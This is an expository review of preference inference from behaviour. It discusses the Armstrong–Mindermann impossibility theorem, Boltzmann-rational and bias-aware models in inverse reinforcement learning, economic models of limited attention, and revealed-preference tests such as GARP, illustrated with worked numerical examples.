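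Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail isn't in the policy, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about it. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people what a rational person would choose in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Their subjects disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Which pair seems sensible therefore depends partly on who is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract people's goals from their behaviour without finding one, which they regard as suggestive but not conclusive.

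A later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour, so an observer must get the rest from elsewhere. This is true, but it doesn't show how much more information is needed. The shortest description of a chess program's moves in every possible position is probably close to the program itself, which scores positions and searches for good ones. If human brains work in a similar way, the shortest description of a person's policy might already contain her goals and typical errors, and few extra bits would be needed to specify the sensible pair of preferences and biases. Nobody knows whether brains work this way. One NeurIPS referee originally called the assumption of complexity strong and unjustified, but found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

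### Would it help to look inside?

An observer who could read the agent's program, or examine a person's brain, would know more than the policy. For example, when the poker player Alice calls Bob's raise, she may want his money and expect to win, or be attracted to him and expect to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two programs she might be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. An observer who read the programs could see that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob to win.

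We can see this because somebody has labelled the variables. Without the labels, we would see only that the second program calculates a number from Bob's manner and calls if the number is below a half. Alice is trying to lose if that number is her own chance of winning, but trying to win Bob's money if it is his. Checking whether the number rises when Bob seems confident helps only if we know how Alice interprets confidence, or assume that her beliefs are roughly accurate, because one player might take it as a sign of a strong hand and another as a sign of a bluff.

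Armstrong generalises this problem in *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*, where "white-box" access means knowledge of an agent's algorithm as well as its behaviour. An observer with a diagram of the algorithm's components still has to decide which to label as beliefs, which as preferences and which as the action selector. The observer may be able to swap the labels for beliefs and preferences without changing the diagram. The observer could also label almost everything as the action selector, so that the other two components only pass on information, which reproduces the indifferent planner.

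The observer can reduce this freedom with assumptions about what the labels mean, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. The observer might then learn a great deal about a person's goals by examining her brain. The observer would certainly see that she doesn't consult a table of her own actions before each junction, which makes the greedy pair a poor description of how she works. But both Armstrong's supporters and his opponents have to define a preference before they can look for one, and the brain may not contain any single component that fits the definition.

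### How people agree about one another's motives

People often agree about each other's motives, which needs explaining if behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals. Armstrong's explanation is that humans share a theory of mind, an evolved ability to interpret others by imagining themselves in their place. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he argues that this ability works because it is similar from person to person, and because people get much the same results when they apply it to themselves. It also leads people to attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. He takes these errors as evidence that it is a product of human evolution and can't be derived from pure logic.

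A commenter on the post doubts that any special ability is needed, since people could learn what a motive is from a few examples, as they do with doorknobs. Armstrong replies that doorknobs exist in the world, while goals are interpretations that we put on agents. The commenter answers with the case of a new factory worker who hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping" and gradually learns the word from the noises, loose belts and shifted gears that go with it. Aliens could likewise learn what "wants to take a walk" means from labelled examples. This seems plausible, but the commenter acknowledges that it doesn't contradict the theorem. The labels come from people and supply the information that unlabelled behaviour lacks.

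Another reader, whose comments Armstrong answers in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, objects, more fundamentally, that it is a fact that a person prefers a happy life to one of agony, even if there are many ways to write her preferences as a function. The reader compares this to temperature, where some things would still be hotter than others even on a scale that gave hotter things lower numbers. Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would have to attribute any specific preferences to us. He compares preferences to Dennett's intentional stance, but Dennett attributes goals to predict behaviour, while Armstrong wants to know which goals to satisfy.

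The temperature comparison is persuasive about feelings. If pain is a real state of a person, then facts about it are evidence beyond what her policy provides. An observer would still have to assume that she wants to avoid the state she is in when she screams. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but her behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

Asking her doesn't remove the need for such premises, because speech is also behaviour. If she says she wishes she exercised more, she could still be fully rational, dislike exercise and like saying this. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) gives the example of a dishonest politician, whose speeches nobody should take literally. Sammy Martin, a commenter on the post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since people discount the future more heavily in their choices than in their stated preferences. The gap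 could show where they are biased, but only if we assume that their underlying preferences are the same in both cases.

### Normative assumptions and the principle of charity

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise. One normative assumption would be that people are noisily rational. Another would be the single statement that anchoring is a bias.

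Philosophers had reached a similar position earlier. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out from them what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposed several constraints on the answer, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should be roughly those he ought to have, given the life he has led. He called the second of these the principle of charity. Donald Davidson, writing at the same time, applied a principle of the same name mainly to language. He argued that we can interpret a speaker only if we treat most of what she believes as true by our own standards.

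These principles are normative assumptions, and the commuter example shows why we need more than one. If we require only that she have good reasons for what she does, the greedy pair fits perfectly, because under it she always gets exactly what she wants. We also need to require that her desires be understandable, which favours liking a view over liking to obey a table. But an observer who is too charitable, and tries to make every action reasonable, will mistake anchoring for a taste for paying more after seeing a large number. To help a shopper, we have to decide which of her actions are errors, and we can't do that just by thinking well of her.

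Davidson and Armstrong disagree about how optional these assumptions are. For Davidson, a creature whose beliefs were mostly false by our standards would give us no reason to say that it had beliefs at all. Armstrong expects that if we met aliens, each side would misjudge the other's motives, by the other's own standards, however much information it had. Lewis held that if all the known constraints allowed two very different accounts of Karl, this would show that we hadn't found all the constraints. The theorem doesn't refute him, since it concerns an observer who starts with no constraints on the planner, but it means that any further constraint has to come from somewhere other than Karl's behaviour.

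Nobody knows how many such assumptions an observer would need. In the optimistic scenario in Armstrong's 2020 post, a few labelled examples teach an algorithm roughly what preferences, beliefs and biases are. It can then understand psychology papers, novels and everyday conversation, and learn the rest from them. In the pessimistic scenario, the categories overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong regards anchoring as formally very close to a taste, and moral ideas about purity seem to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The algorithm would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make mistakes on new ones. It couldn't use the psychology papers to correct itself, because it would need to know what a preference is to understand them.

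## Inferring goals by assuming a particular kind of mistake

Researchers usually get around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem by assuming that the agent makes a particular kind of mistake, then inferring the goal that best explains its behaviour given such mistakes. The assumptions range from purely random mistakes to detailed models of temptation, forgetting and inattention.

### Noisy rationality

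The simplest error model is the noisy rationality that Cao and colleagues assumed. In its standard form, the probability that the agent chooses option a is

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We calculate exp(βU) for every option and divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better options. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. Economists call this the logit model, and machine-learning researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. It describes an agent that adds a random error to the utility of each option, drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, and then picks the option with the highest total.

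The observer can then infer the goal with Bayes' rule:

P(U | choices) ∝ P(choices | U) × P(U).

P(U) is the probability the observer gave the goal beforehand, and P(choices | U) comes from the error model. Suppose the observer considers two goals for the commuter equally likely. Either the view is worth 12 minutes to her, which makes the long road better by 2 minutes, or it is worth nothing, which makes the long road worse by 10. If β is 0.2 per minute, she takes the long road with probability 60% in the first case and 12% in the second. One trip by the lake then raises the probability that she likes the view from 50% to 83%. If β is 0.02, the same trip raises it only to 53%. The observer learns more from each trip by assuming a higher β, which means assuming that she chooses more carefully. But the observer will be badly misled if she takes the long road because of an old report of roadworks,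 since neither candidate goal allows for a false belief.

Choices between the same two options can't separate β from the strength of a preference. If the utilities differ by Δ, the agent picks the better option with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

A utility gap of 1 with β = 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 0.5. With more data we can estimate the 73% more precisely, but we still can't tell which pair of values is right.

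If β is the same in all of an agent's choices, getting it wrong only rescales the inferred utilities without changing their order. The error matters more when an observer compares people. Suppose one person picks opera over football 73% of the time and another does so 95% of the time. The second person's preference may be about three times as strong, or it may be equally strong and their β about three times as high. The difference matters to someone deciding which of them should get a single opera ticket.

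Measuring preferences in a common unit, such as minutes, can help. Suppose roadworks change the length of the commuter's detour. She takes the long road 73% of the time when it adds 10 minutes and 50% of the time when it adds 15. The view is then worth 15 minutes to her, since she is indifferent at that point, and β is 0.2 per minute, because 0.2 × (15 − 10) = 1. This works only if β stays the same as the detour grows. It also measures her liking for the view in minutes, and a minute may be worth more to her than to somebody else.

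### Errors that can explain anything

In 1995, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, which applies noisy rationality to games. In this model, each player chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and works out those payoffs knowing that the other players make mistakes too. Researchers have fitted it to the choices of many experimental subjects.

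In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok prove that the theory can fit any pattern of play in any game where players move simultaneously, if researchers can choose any distribution in which each error averages zero. A good fit therefore means little unless researchers restrict the errors further.

A two-action example shows how this can happen. Action A pays a player £1 more than action B on average, yet she chooses B 90% of the time. Suppose her errors add £2 to B's appeal 90% of the time and subtract £18 the other 10%. The errors average zero (0.9 × £2 − 0.1 × £18 = 0), but B looks £1 better than A 90% of the time, so she picks it that often. We could construct errors in the same way for any other percentage.

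The logit model excludes this example. If the errors for A and B come independently from the same distribution, they are as likely to favour one action as the other, so the player must choose the better action more than half the time. Researchers can also require the errors to follow the same distribution in several games, so that an assumption made to fit one game limits what the theory can predict in the others. Either restriction allows the theory to rule out some behaviour. Without any restriction, errors can explain every choice, even in these games, where the experimenter usually takes the goal as known because the payoffs are in money.

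### Mistakes with a pattern

Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but people often repeat the same mistake. Suppose a woman smokes every day and wishes she didn't. If her errors were random and she picked the worse option 27% of the time, the chance that she would smoke ten cigarettes in a row by mistake would be about two in a million. An observer who allows only for random error will therefore conclude that she wants to smoke.

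Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, extended the model to cover false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Their agents still choose noisily, but may also be wrong about which places are open, and may discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to it today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to it today. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

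A "naive" agent doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around them. In the paper's main example, Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Alice's walk is informative because she set out for the café but stopped at the doughnut shop. Suppose the shop is three steps from her starting point, the café is two steps beyond it, and k = 1. At the start, the café is worth a sixth of its full value V to her, and the doughnut a quarter of its value D, so she heads for the café only if V is more than 1.5D. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth D and the café V/3, so she gives in only if V is less than 3D. If she is naive and makes no random errors, V must therefore lie between 1.5D and 3D, which means she prefers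 the café even though she ate the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues put a prior probability on every combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent, and used Bayes' rule to update all of them together. They compared the results with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 subjects rated explanations of the two walks after seeing evidence that the agent preferred the café. They rated succumbing to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In another experiment, subjects wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence. A popular explanation was now that the agent had a false belief. For example, the agent might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The three most common kinds of explanation matched the model's three highest-rated ones.

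The last experiment showed an agent choosing doughnuts twice and the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The model assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 human subjects, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split and only weakly supports the model. But it counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the favourite.

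These experiments test whether a program interprets behaviour as people do. They can't show that either interpretation is right, because the agents were drawings on a grid with no preferences of their own. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work. Agreement with people is still useful if, as Armstrong argues, the missing normative assumptions come from human judgement.

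Later research added more kinds of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes agents that can temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out the wrong action. In one puzzle, an agent uses up a key on the first of two doors and can no longer reach a red gem. People watching recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one the agent could now reach without a key. In a second puzzle, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer". People inferred that it meant "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured words such as "reap" that took fewer moves to spell from there.

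The model that included every kind of mistake matched people's judgements best overall in both puzzles, although simpler models did slightly better on slips of action. The samples were small (18 and 27 people after exclusions), and the researchers designed the mistakes to be kinds that the model included.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Listing biases by hand is laborious, and the list may be incomplete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole decision procedure instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and returning a policy. The demonstrators were simulated agents in grid worlds, with built-in biases such as hyperbolic discounting and overconfidence.

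Because of the impossibility theorem, they had to supply some information beyond the behaviour. In one version, the learner was given the true rewards for some tasks, so it could learn the demonstrator's mistakes there and use them to infer rewards elsewhere. In the other, it started from the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network is only an approximate planner, and replacing an exact planner with one lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to compromise between learning from data and building in known biases.

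One such compromise is to assume that the agent's computation is limited. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that an agent uses a known procedure whose results improve with each round of calculation, such as a search through possible moves, but stops after an unknown number of rounds. They infer this number, the agent's "budget", together with its goal. They tested their model on people's routes, what speakers meant by their words, and human chess moves, and it predicted these as well as Boltzmann models or better. The inferred budgets were also higher for more skilled chess players.

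A limit on an agent's computation can be easier to identify than general irrationality because it predicts where mistakes will occur. A chess player who looks only two moves ahead will find a two-move win and miss a five-move one, however much she wants to win. In a Boltzmann model, the frequency of a mistake depends only on how much utility it loses, so a player who misses the five-move win should be just as likely to miss an equally valuable short one.

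Forgetfulness also shows in behaviour. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated agents that see an object in one room and must remember it to choose the correct exit from a maze, but may forget it at any step. Agents with a 40% chance of forgetting look at the object for longer, those with a 70% chance go back to check, and those with no memory guess without looking. Within 100 steps, the method recovered how forgetful an agent was. However, Zhu and colleagues gave it the agent's reward, the rules of the maze and the general form of the forgetting, so they inferred part of D with U already known. They have not yet tried the method on people.

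Every method of this kind fixes some quantities in order to estimate others. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) makes this explicit in a general framework that divides a planner's parameters into normative ones, which the researcher imposes, and descriptive ones, which the researcher estimates from behaviour. The descriptive parameters can include how optimistic the agent's beliefs are and how flexibly it decides, as well as its utility function. Most existing methods of inferring rewards are special cases of this framework, and in nearly all of them the researcher assumes that the agent is close to ideal and estimates only the agent's utility.

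### How mistakes can help the observer

An observer who knows what kind of mistake an agent makes can infer a goal that a perfect reasoner's behaviour would not reveal. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the two rewards are worth to her, so her path doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the reward she values more. As at the fork, her move is informative because it varies with her goal.

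Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer, from a person's yes-or-no decisions, how bad she considers each of the two errors she can make. A doctor, for instance, can treat a healthy patient or fail to treat a sick one. If every patient is obviously sick or healthy, she makes the same decisions however she weighs the errors. But suppose some cases are doubtful, and she treats everybody whose chance of being sick is above 20% and nobody below it. At exactly 20%, the two risks must balance, so missing a sick patient is four times as bad to her as treating a healthy one. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertain decisions can sometimes identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

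### What a wrong error model costs

All of these gains depend on assuming the kind of mistake the agent actually makes. Misspecification means using a wrong model of how the agent's goal leads to its behaviour, and some misspecifications do much more harm than others.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong models of the agent still lead to a usable reward function when the observer knows the agent's whole policy. They show that an observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, as long as the agent's most frequent action in every state is the best one. A Boltzmann agent also takes its best actions most often, so the observer correctly identifies the best action from the policy, whatever the exact probabilities.

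Mistakes about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to new states, are more dangerous. The student in the earlier example gets 6 from the library, one step away, and 10 from the café, two steps away. If her discount factor is 0.5, the café is worth 5 to her at the outset, and with β = 1 she goes to the library 73% of the time. An observer who knows β and the library's reward, but thinks her discount factor is 0.9, will infer the café's reward c by solving 6 − 0.9c = 1. This gives c ≈ 5.6, so the observer concludes that she likes the library better. If the café moved next door to the library, the observer would still expect her to choose the library more often than not, but she would nearly always go to the café.

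In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild misspecification can make the inferred reward very different from the true one. This is a worst-case result, like the limits Bellot and colleagues derived for unknown beliefs, and it doesn't show how large the error usually is. *Human irrationality* provides some evidence on that from simulations, in which treating a systematically biased agent as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior.

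A wrong error model can also make an observer too confident. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, examined programs that watch an agent move and calculate the probability of each place it might be going. A widely used formula, which Ramirez and Geffner devised, compares the cheapest route to each goal that includes the observed moves with the cheapest that doesn't. If the extra cost is c, the goal gets a score of

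1 / (1 + exp(βc)),

and dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

If the agent walks in a circle, the detour adds the same cost for every goal, so it should not favour any of them. But suppose two goals have extra costs of 0 and 2, and β = 1. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.119, which gives the first goal a probability of 81%. If the circle adds 4 to both costs, the scores fall to 0.0180 and 0.0025, and the first goal's probability rises to 88%. The 1 in the formula lowers the better goal's score when costs are low, and this effect fades as costs rise. Masters and Sardina prove that this increase in probability always happens when one path is worse than another by the same amount for every goal.

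In their own three-goal grid with β = 0.1, the leading goal's probability rises from 42% to 47% after one loop and to 48% after ten. With β = 1, the formula gives a zigzagging agent a 98% probability of heading for one goal and, half a dozen steps later, a 99% probability of heading for another. A competing formula, by Vered and others, has a different fault. As the path becomes more wasteful, it increasingly favours whichever goal is furthest from the start.

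They fix this by lowering β as the path becomes less efficient. To set β, they divide the cost of the best route to each goal by the cost of the best route that includes the observed moves, take the highest of these ratios, and raise it to a power that controls how fast confidence falls. They also drop the 1 from the formula. With the power set to 2, one loop reduces the leading goal's probability from 98% to 58%, and ten loops reduce it to 34%, close to an even split among the three goals.

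The size of this fall depends on the chosen power, which the behaviour doesn't determine, but it makes sense that there is a fall. An agent that walks in circles is probably not trying hard to save steps, so its earlier, apparently purposeful steps are weaker evidence than they seemed. An observer who used Bayes' rule with β unknown would reach a similar conclusion. The examples are calculations on a map, so they show how the formulas behave but not how often real agents walk this way.

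### Limited attention and shortlists

Economists have tended to model mistakes as the result of a procedure, rather than as noise added to a choice. They specify steps that can lead to a poor choice, and ask what an agent's choices imply about its preferences if it follows those steps.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) model a person who has a stable ranking of the options but may overlook some of them, and who chooses the best of those she considers. Without any limit on what she could overlook, the model would fit any choices, because she might have noticed only what she chose. They therefore assume that removing an option she overlooks doesn't change which other options she considers.

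This condition lets us infer some of her preferences, but not that she prefers what she chose to everything else available, since she may not have noticed the rest. Suppose she chooses x when y is available, and chooses something else when y is removed. She must have considered y, because removing an overlooked option would have changed nothing, so she prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that her choices reveal no other preferences, except those that follow from linking such comparisons in a chain.

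Suppose a shopper chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, and picks tea when all three are on offer. Removing coffee from the three changes her choice from tea to cocoa, so she prefers tea to coffee. Removing cocoa instead doesn't change her choice, so cocoa could be her favourite drink, her least favourite or in between.

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analyses these same four choices and shows how much the inferred preferences depend on the form of inattention assumed. In a related model called "overwhelming choice", people overlook options because there are too many, so anything a person considers in a large set she also considers in a smaller one. The shopper noticed tea among three drinks, so she must have noticed it when she turned it down for cocoa. She therefore prefers cocoa to tea, which the first model left open.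 She may also prefer coffee to tea, which the first model ruled out.

Her choices also fit a procedure called shortlisting, which Manzini and Mariotti proposed in 2007. A person first eliminates options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another. The shopper might rule out cocoa whenever coffee is available, perhaps because coffee is cheaper, and then choose the remaining drink she likes best, preferring cocoa to tea and tea to coffee. Her choices fit 11 combinations of preference and attention under the limited-attention model, 6 under overwhelming choice, and 12 pairs of criteria under shortlisting. She has already chosen from every possible set of the three drinks, so there are no other combinations to offer her that could narrow these possibilities down.

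Akgün and Gerasimou tested all three models on data from two online experiments with members of a knitting website. In one, 277 people chose from every possible set of two or more of four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 of the 26 possible sets of two or more of five ponchos. A single stable ranking perfectly fitted the choices of 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. The table shows how many of the other people each model could explain, and how often it could explain simulated random choices.

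| Model | Dresses: 82 people | Dresses: random choices | Ponchos: 167 people | Ponchos: random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Shortlisting | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |

Limited attention fits best, but its perfect score on the ponchos is no evidence for it, because it also fits all 10,000 random simulations. The experiment never offered exactly three ponchos, so a theorist can assume whatever attention to those missing sets is needed to explain the other choices. Shortlisting explains few people's choices, but it would hardly ever explain random ones, so those few people are better evidence that somebody uses the procedure.

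Even a model that fits meaningfully may leave a person's preferences unclear. The limited-attention model fits each dress chooser it explains with an average of 1,932 combinations of preference and attention. Akgün and Gerasimou narrow these to about 8 by discarding any combination where the same ranking would still fit if the person considered more of the options. This is a normative assumption in favour of rationality. Alternatively, we could treat these people as ordinary utility maximisers who occasionally made mistakes. For nearly all of them, one or sometimes two rankings would then fit best, usually with only one or two choices counted as mistakes. To infer a definite goal, an observer has to accept a model that doesn't explain every choice.

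### Procedures that choices can identify

An observer can completely identify some decision procedures from how often a person chooses each option. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) suppose that a person deliberates with probability α, in which case she takes the option she ranks highest. Otherwise she chooses intuitively, with the probability of each option proportional to a weight that reflects how attractive or noticeable it is. They prove that choice frequencies from all sets of two and three options determine α, the ranking and the relative weights.

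Suppose she ranks A above B and B above C, α is 0.46, and the three weights are equal. She then picks the better of any two options 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 73% of the time. The logit model with β = 1 and gaps of 1 gives the same figure for A against B and for B against C, but the models disagree elsewhere:

| Choice | Dual-system model | Logit model |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 73% | 88% |
| A, B and C from all three | 64%, 18%, 18% | 67%, 24%, 9% |

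The last row shows how the choices identify α. Deliberation never selects B or C when A is available, so their equal shares mean that their intuitive weights are equal. When only B and C are on offer, any lead for B must therefore come from deliberation, and a share of 73% means that α is 0.46. This result holds only if the person follows the assumed procedure. Treating the deliberate ranking as what she really wants is also a normative assumption, since a person might trust her intuitions more than her deliberation.

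Observing choices at different prices can sometimes replace observing choices from different sets of options. In *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, Patel (2025) assumes that people with the same income have the same preferences, but that each person ignores a product if it costs more than a personal threshold. Patel shows that sales at different prices can reveal how much a price rise harms consumers, without surveys of what they noticed. The key figure is the lowest price at which nobody buys, which shows what the product is worth to everyone, provided that some people consider it at any price.

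Sales data often also fit a very different account. Suppose 80% of people buy a product at £2, 50% at £5, and nobody at £10, with sales falling steadily in between. They might all be fully attentive and value it at different amounts, spread evenly from £0 to £10. Or they might all value it at £10 but stop considering it above some threshold price, with thresholds spread evenly over the same range. If the price rises from £2 to £5, half the population keeps buying and loses £3 each on either account. The 30% who stop buying lose £1.50 each on average if they are attentive, because they valued the product at little more than they paid, but £8 each if they have merely stopped considering it. The average loss across the population is £1.95 on the first account and £3.90 on the second. The second figure could be higher still, because these sales don't rule out a value above £10.

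Patel proves that if income doesn't affect whether people buy, the price-threshold model can reproduce any sales data that fit the standard model of attentive buyers with different tastes. As with the advertised drink, a shop forecasting its sales at these prices doesn't need to choose between the two models, but a regulator would need evidence beyond the sales data about whether buyers are paying attention.

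The hardest case is when an observer sees only market shares and the population contains several types of chooser. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, write the shares as

p = Mπ,

where π contains the proportion of each type and M the probability that each type chooses each option. They ask when the shares determine π, given only a list of which types could ever choose which options. The answer is that it must be possible to pair every type with a different option that it might choose. If this is possible, only one mixture of types fits the shares for almost any values of the probabilities in M. If it isn't, no values will work.

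For example, suppose everybody ranks A above B and B above C, but some people consider only one option, some consider two and some consider all three. We can pair those who consider all three with A, the only option they choose, those who consider two with B, and those who consider one with C. Suppose also that people who consider one option are equally likely to consider any of the three, and people who consider two are equally likely to consider any pair. Then those who consider one option choose C a third of the time, and nobody else chooses it. If C's share of choices is 10%, 30% of people consider one option. If B's share is 20%, another 30% consider two, and the remaining 40% consider all three. We had to assume the probabilities in M to calculate these figures, because the list alone doesn't provide them. Kops and colleagues show that, under further conditions, observing choices on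 several occasions can identify these probabilities too.

The pairing fails if one group always buys A out of habit and another compares everything and prefers A. Both groups can be paired only with A, so market shares will never reveal how large each group is. Their sizes would matter to a policymaker considering a fourth option that everybody would rank above A, because only the second group would switch to it.

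## Testing whether choices are consistent with any stable goal

Economists can test whether a person chooses rationally without knowing what she wants. They offer her many budgets, or collect records of what she bought at many prices, and look for cycles in the preferences her choices reveal. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits her choices if and only if they satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A violation of GARP therefore counts against every stable goal, provided that she prefers more of each good to less.

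### A violation and its cost

Suppose a shopper buys rice and beans on two occasions, and the prices swap in between:

| Prices per kilo | She buys | She spends | The other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice £1, beans £2 | 1 kg of rice, 4 kg of beans | £9 | £6 |
| Rice £2, beans £1 | 4 kg of rice, 1 kg of beans | £9 | £6 |

Each time, she could have bought the other bundle and had £3 left over. She therefore reveals a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which no utility function can represent.

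GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists also measure how far a set of choices is from passing. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. For a fraction e, we count the bundle a shopper bought as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what she spent. The index is the value of e at which the contradictions disappear as we lower it from 1. On both occasions, our shopper's other bundle would have cost 6/9 of what she spent. If e is above 6/9, each bundle is strictly preferred to the other, which is a contradiction. At 6/9 neither preference is strict, so her index is 6/9, or about 0.67.

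The index means we would have to cut her budgets by a third to remove the violation. Equivalently, some utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as anything she could have bought for two-thirds of the money. The minimum function from the earlier example, min(x + 2y, 2x + y), does this, and ranks the two bundles equally. If that is her utility function, she twice paid £9 when she could have bought an equally good bundle for £6. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that treating violations as overspending has a considerable practical advantage when researchers measure departures from rational choice.

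However, the index does not measure overspending from bad timing. Suppose a household buys 10 kilos of rice in a month when it costs £2 a kilo and 2 kilos in a month when it costs £1 a kilo. These purchases satisfy GARP, but the household could have bought the same amount of rice for £14 instead of £22 by buying the larger amount in the cheaper month.

An index of 1 doesn't guarantee that choices satisfy GARP either. If the shopper's other bundle had cost £6 on the first occasion and exactly £9 on the second, her choices would still violate GARP, but the slightest reduction in e would remove the contradiction. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 when two costs are exactly equal, as here.

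### Why a rational shopper might fail

The shopper's failure shows that no single utility function over rice and beans, with more always better, fits the record of her purchases and prices. It doesn't show that she reasons badly. She may have misread the labels or miscalculated, but there are other explanations:

- Her tastes changed between the two purchases.
- The shop had nearly sold out of whichever food was cheap, and had only a kilo left. She could not have bought the other bundle, and spending the rest of her money on the dearer food was the best she could do.
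- She takes a high price as a sign of quality, so rice at £2 and rice at £1 are different goods to her.
- The observer recorded the prices against the wrong dates. She really bought 4 kilos of rice when rice was cheap and 4 kilos of beans when beans were cheap, like the shopper in the earlier example, whose choices satisfied GARP.

Recording errors can greatly affect the results of these tests. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) describes a 1973 study by Battalio and others of women in a psychiatric hospital, who bought goods at its shop while the researchers made large changes to the prices. Between 5% and 50% of the women violated revealed preference, depending on how the researchers allowed for mistakes in the records.

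Many later experiments guard against changing tastes by asking for all the choices in one sitting. The researcher then picks one of the choices at random and gives the participant what she chose. She has a reason to take every choice seriously, since any of them could be the one picked. She also eats no crisps between choices, so she doesn't grow tired of them.

### How often random choices would pass

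Passing may be weak evidence of a stable goal if the test is easy. Suppose someone spends £9 at each of the two sets of prices above, but picks a point on each budget line at random. She violates GARP only if she buys less than 3 kilos of the cheaper food both times. Any amount from 0 to 9 kilos is equally likely, so the probability of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. About 89% of random shoppers would therefore pass.

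Only 1 in 81 shoppers choosing at random would have an index as low as 0.67, because that requires buying no more than a kilo of the cheap food each time. This suggests that the shopper in the table wasn't choosing at random. She bought little of whatever was cheap, and empty shelves or a belief that expensive food is better would explain this more naturally than carelessness.

Some budget changes can't produce a violation. If a shopper's income rises so much that she can afford everything she could before, her new purchase may be revealed preferred to the old one, but not the reverse. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, cite this as a weakness of tests on annual household data, because incomes tend to grow while relative prices change little.

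*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the standard way to measure how demanding a test is. The researcher simulates many consumers who choose at random from the budgets in the study and calculates the proportion who violate GARP. This proportion is the power of the test, and it is only 11% for the two budgets above. Adding budgets that cross one another raises it.

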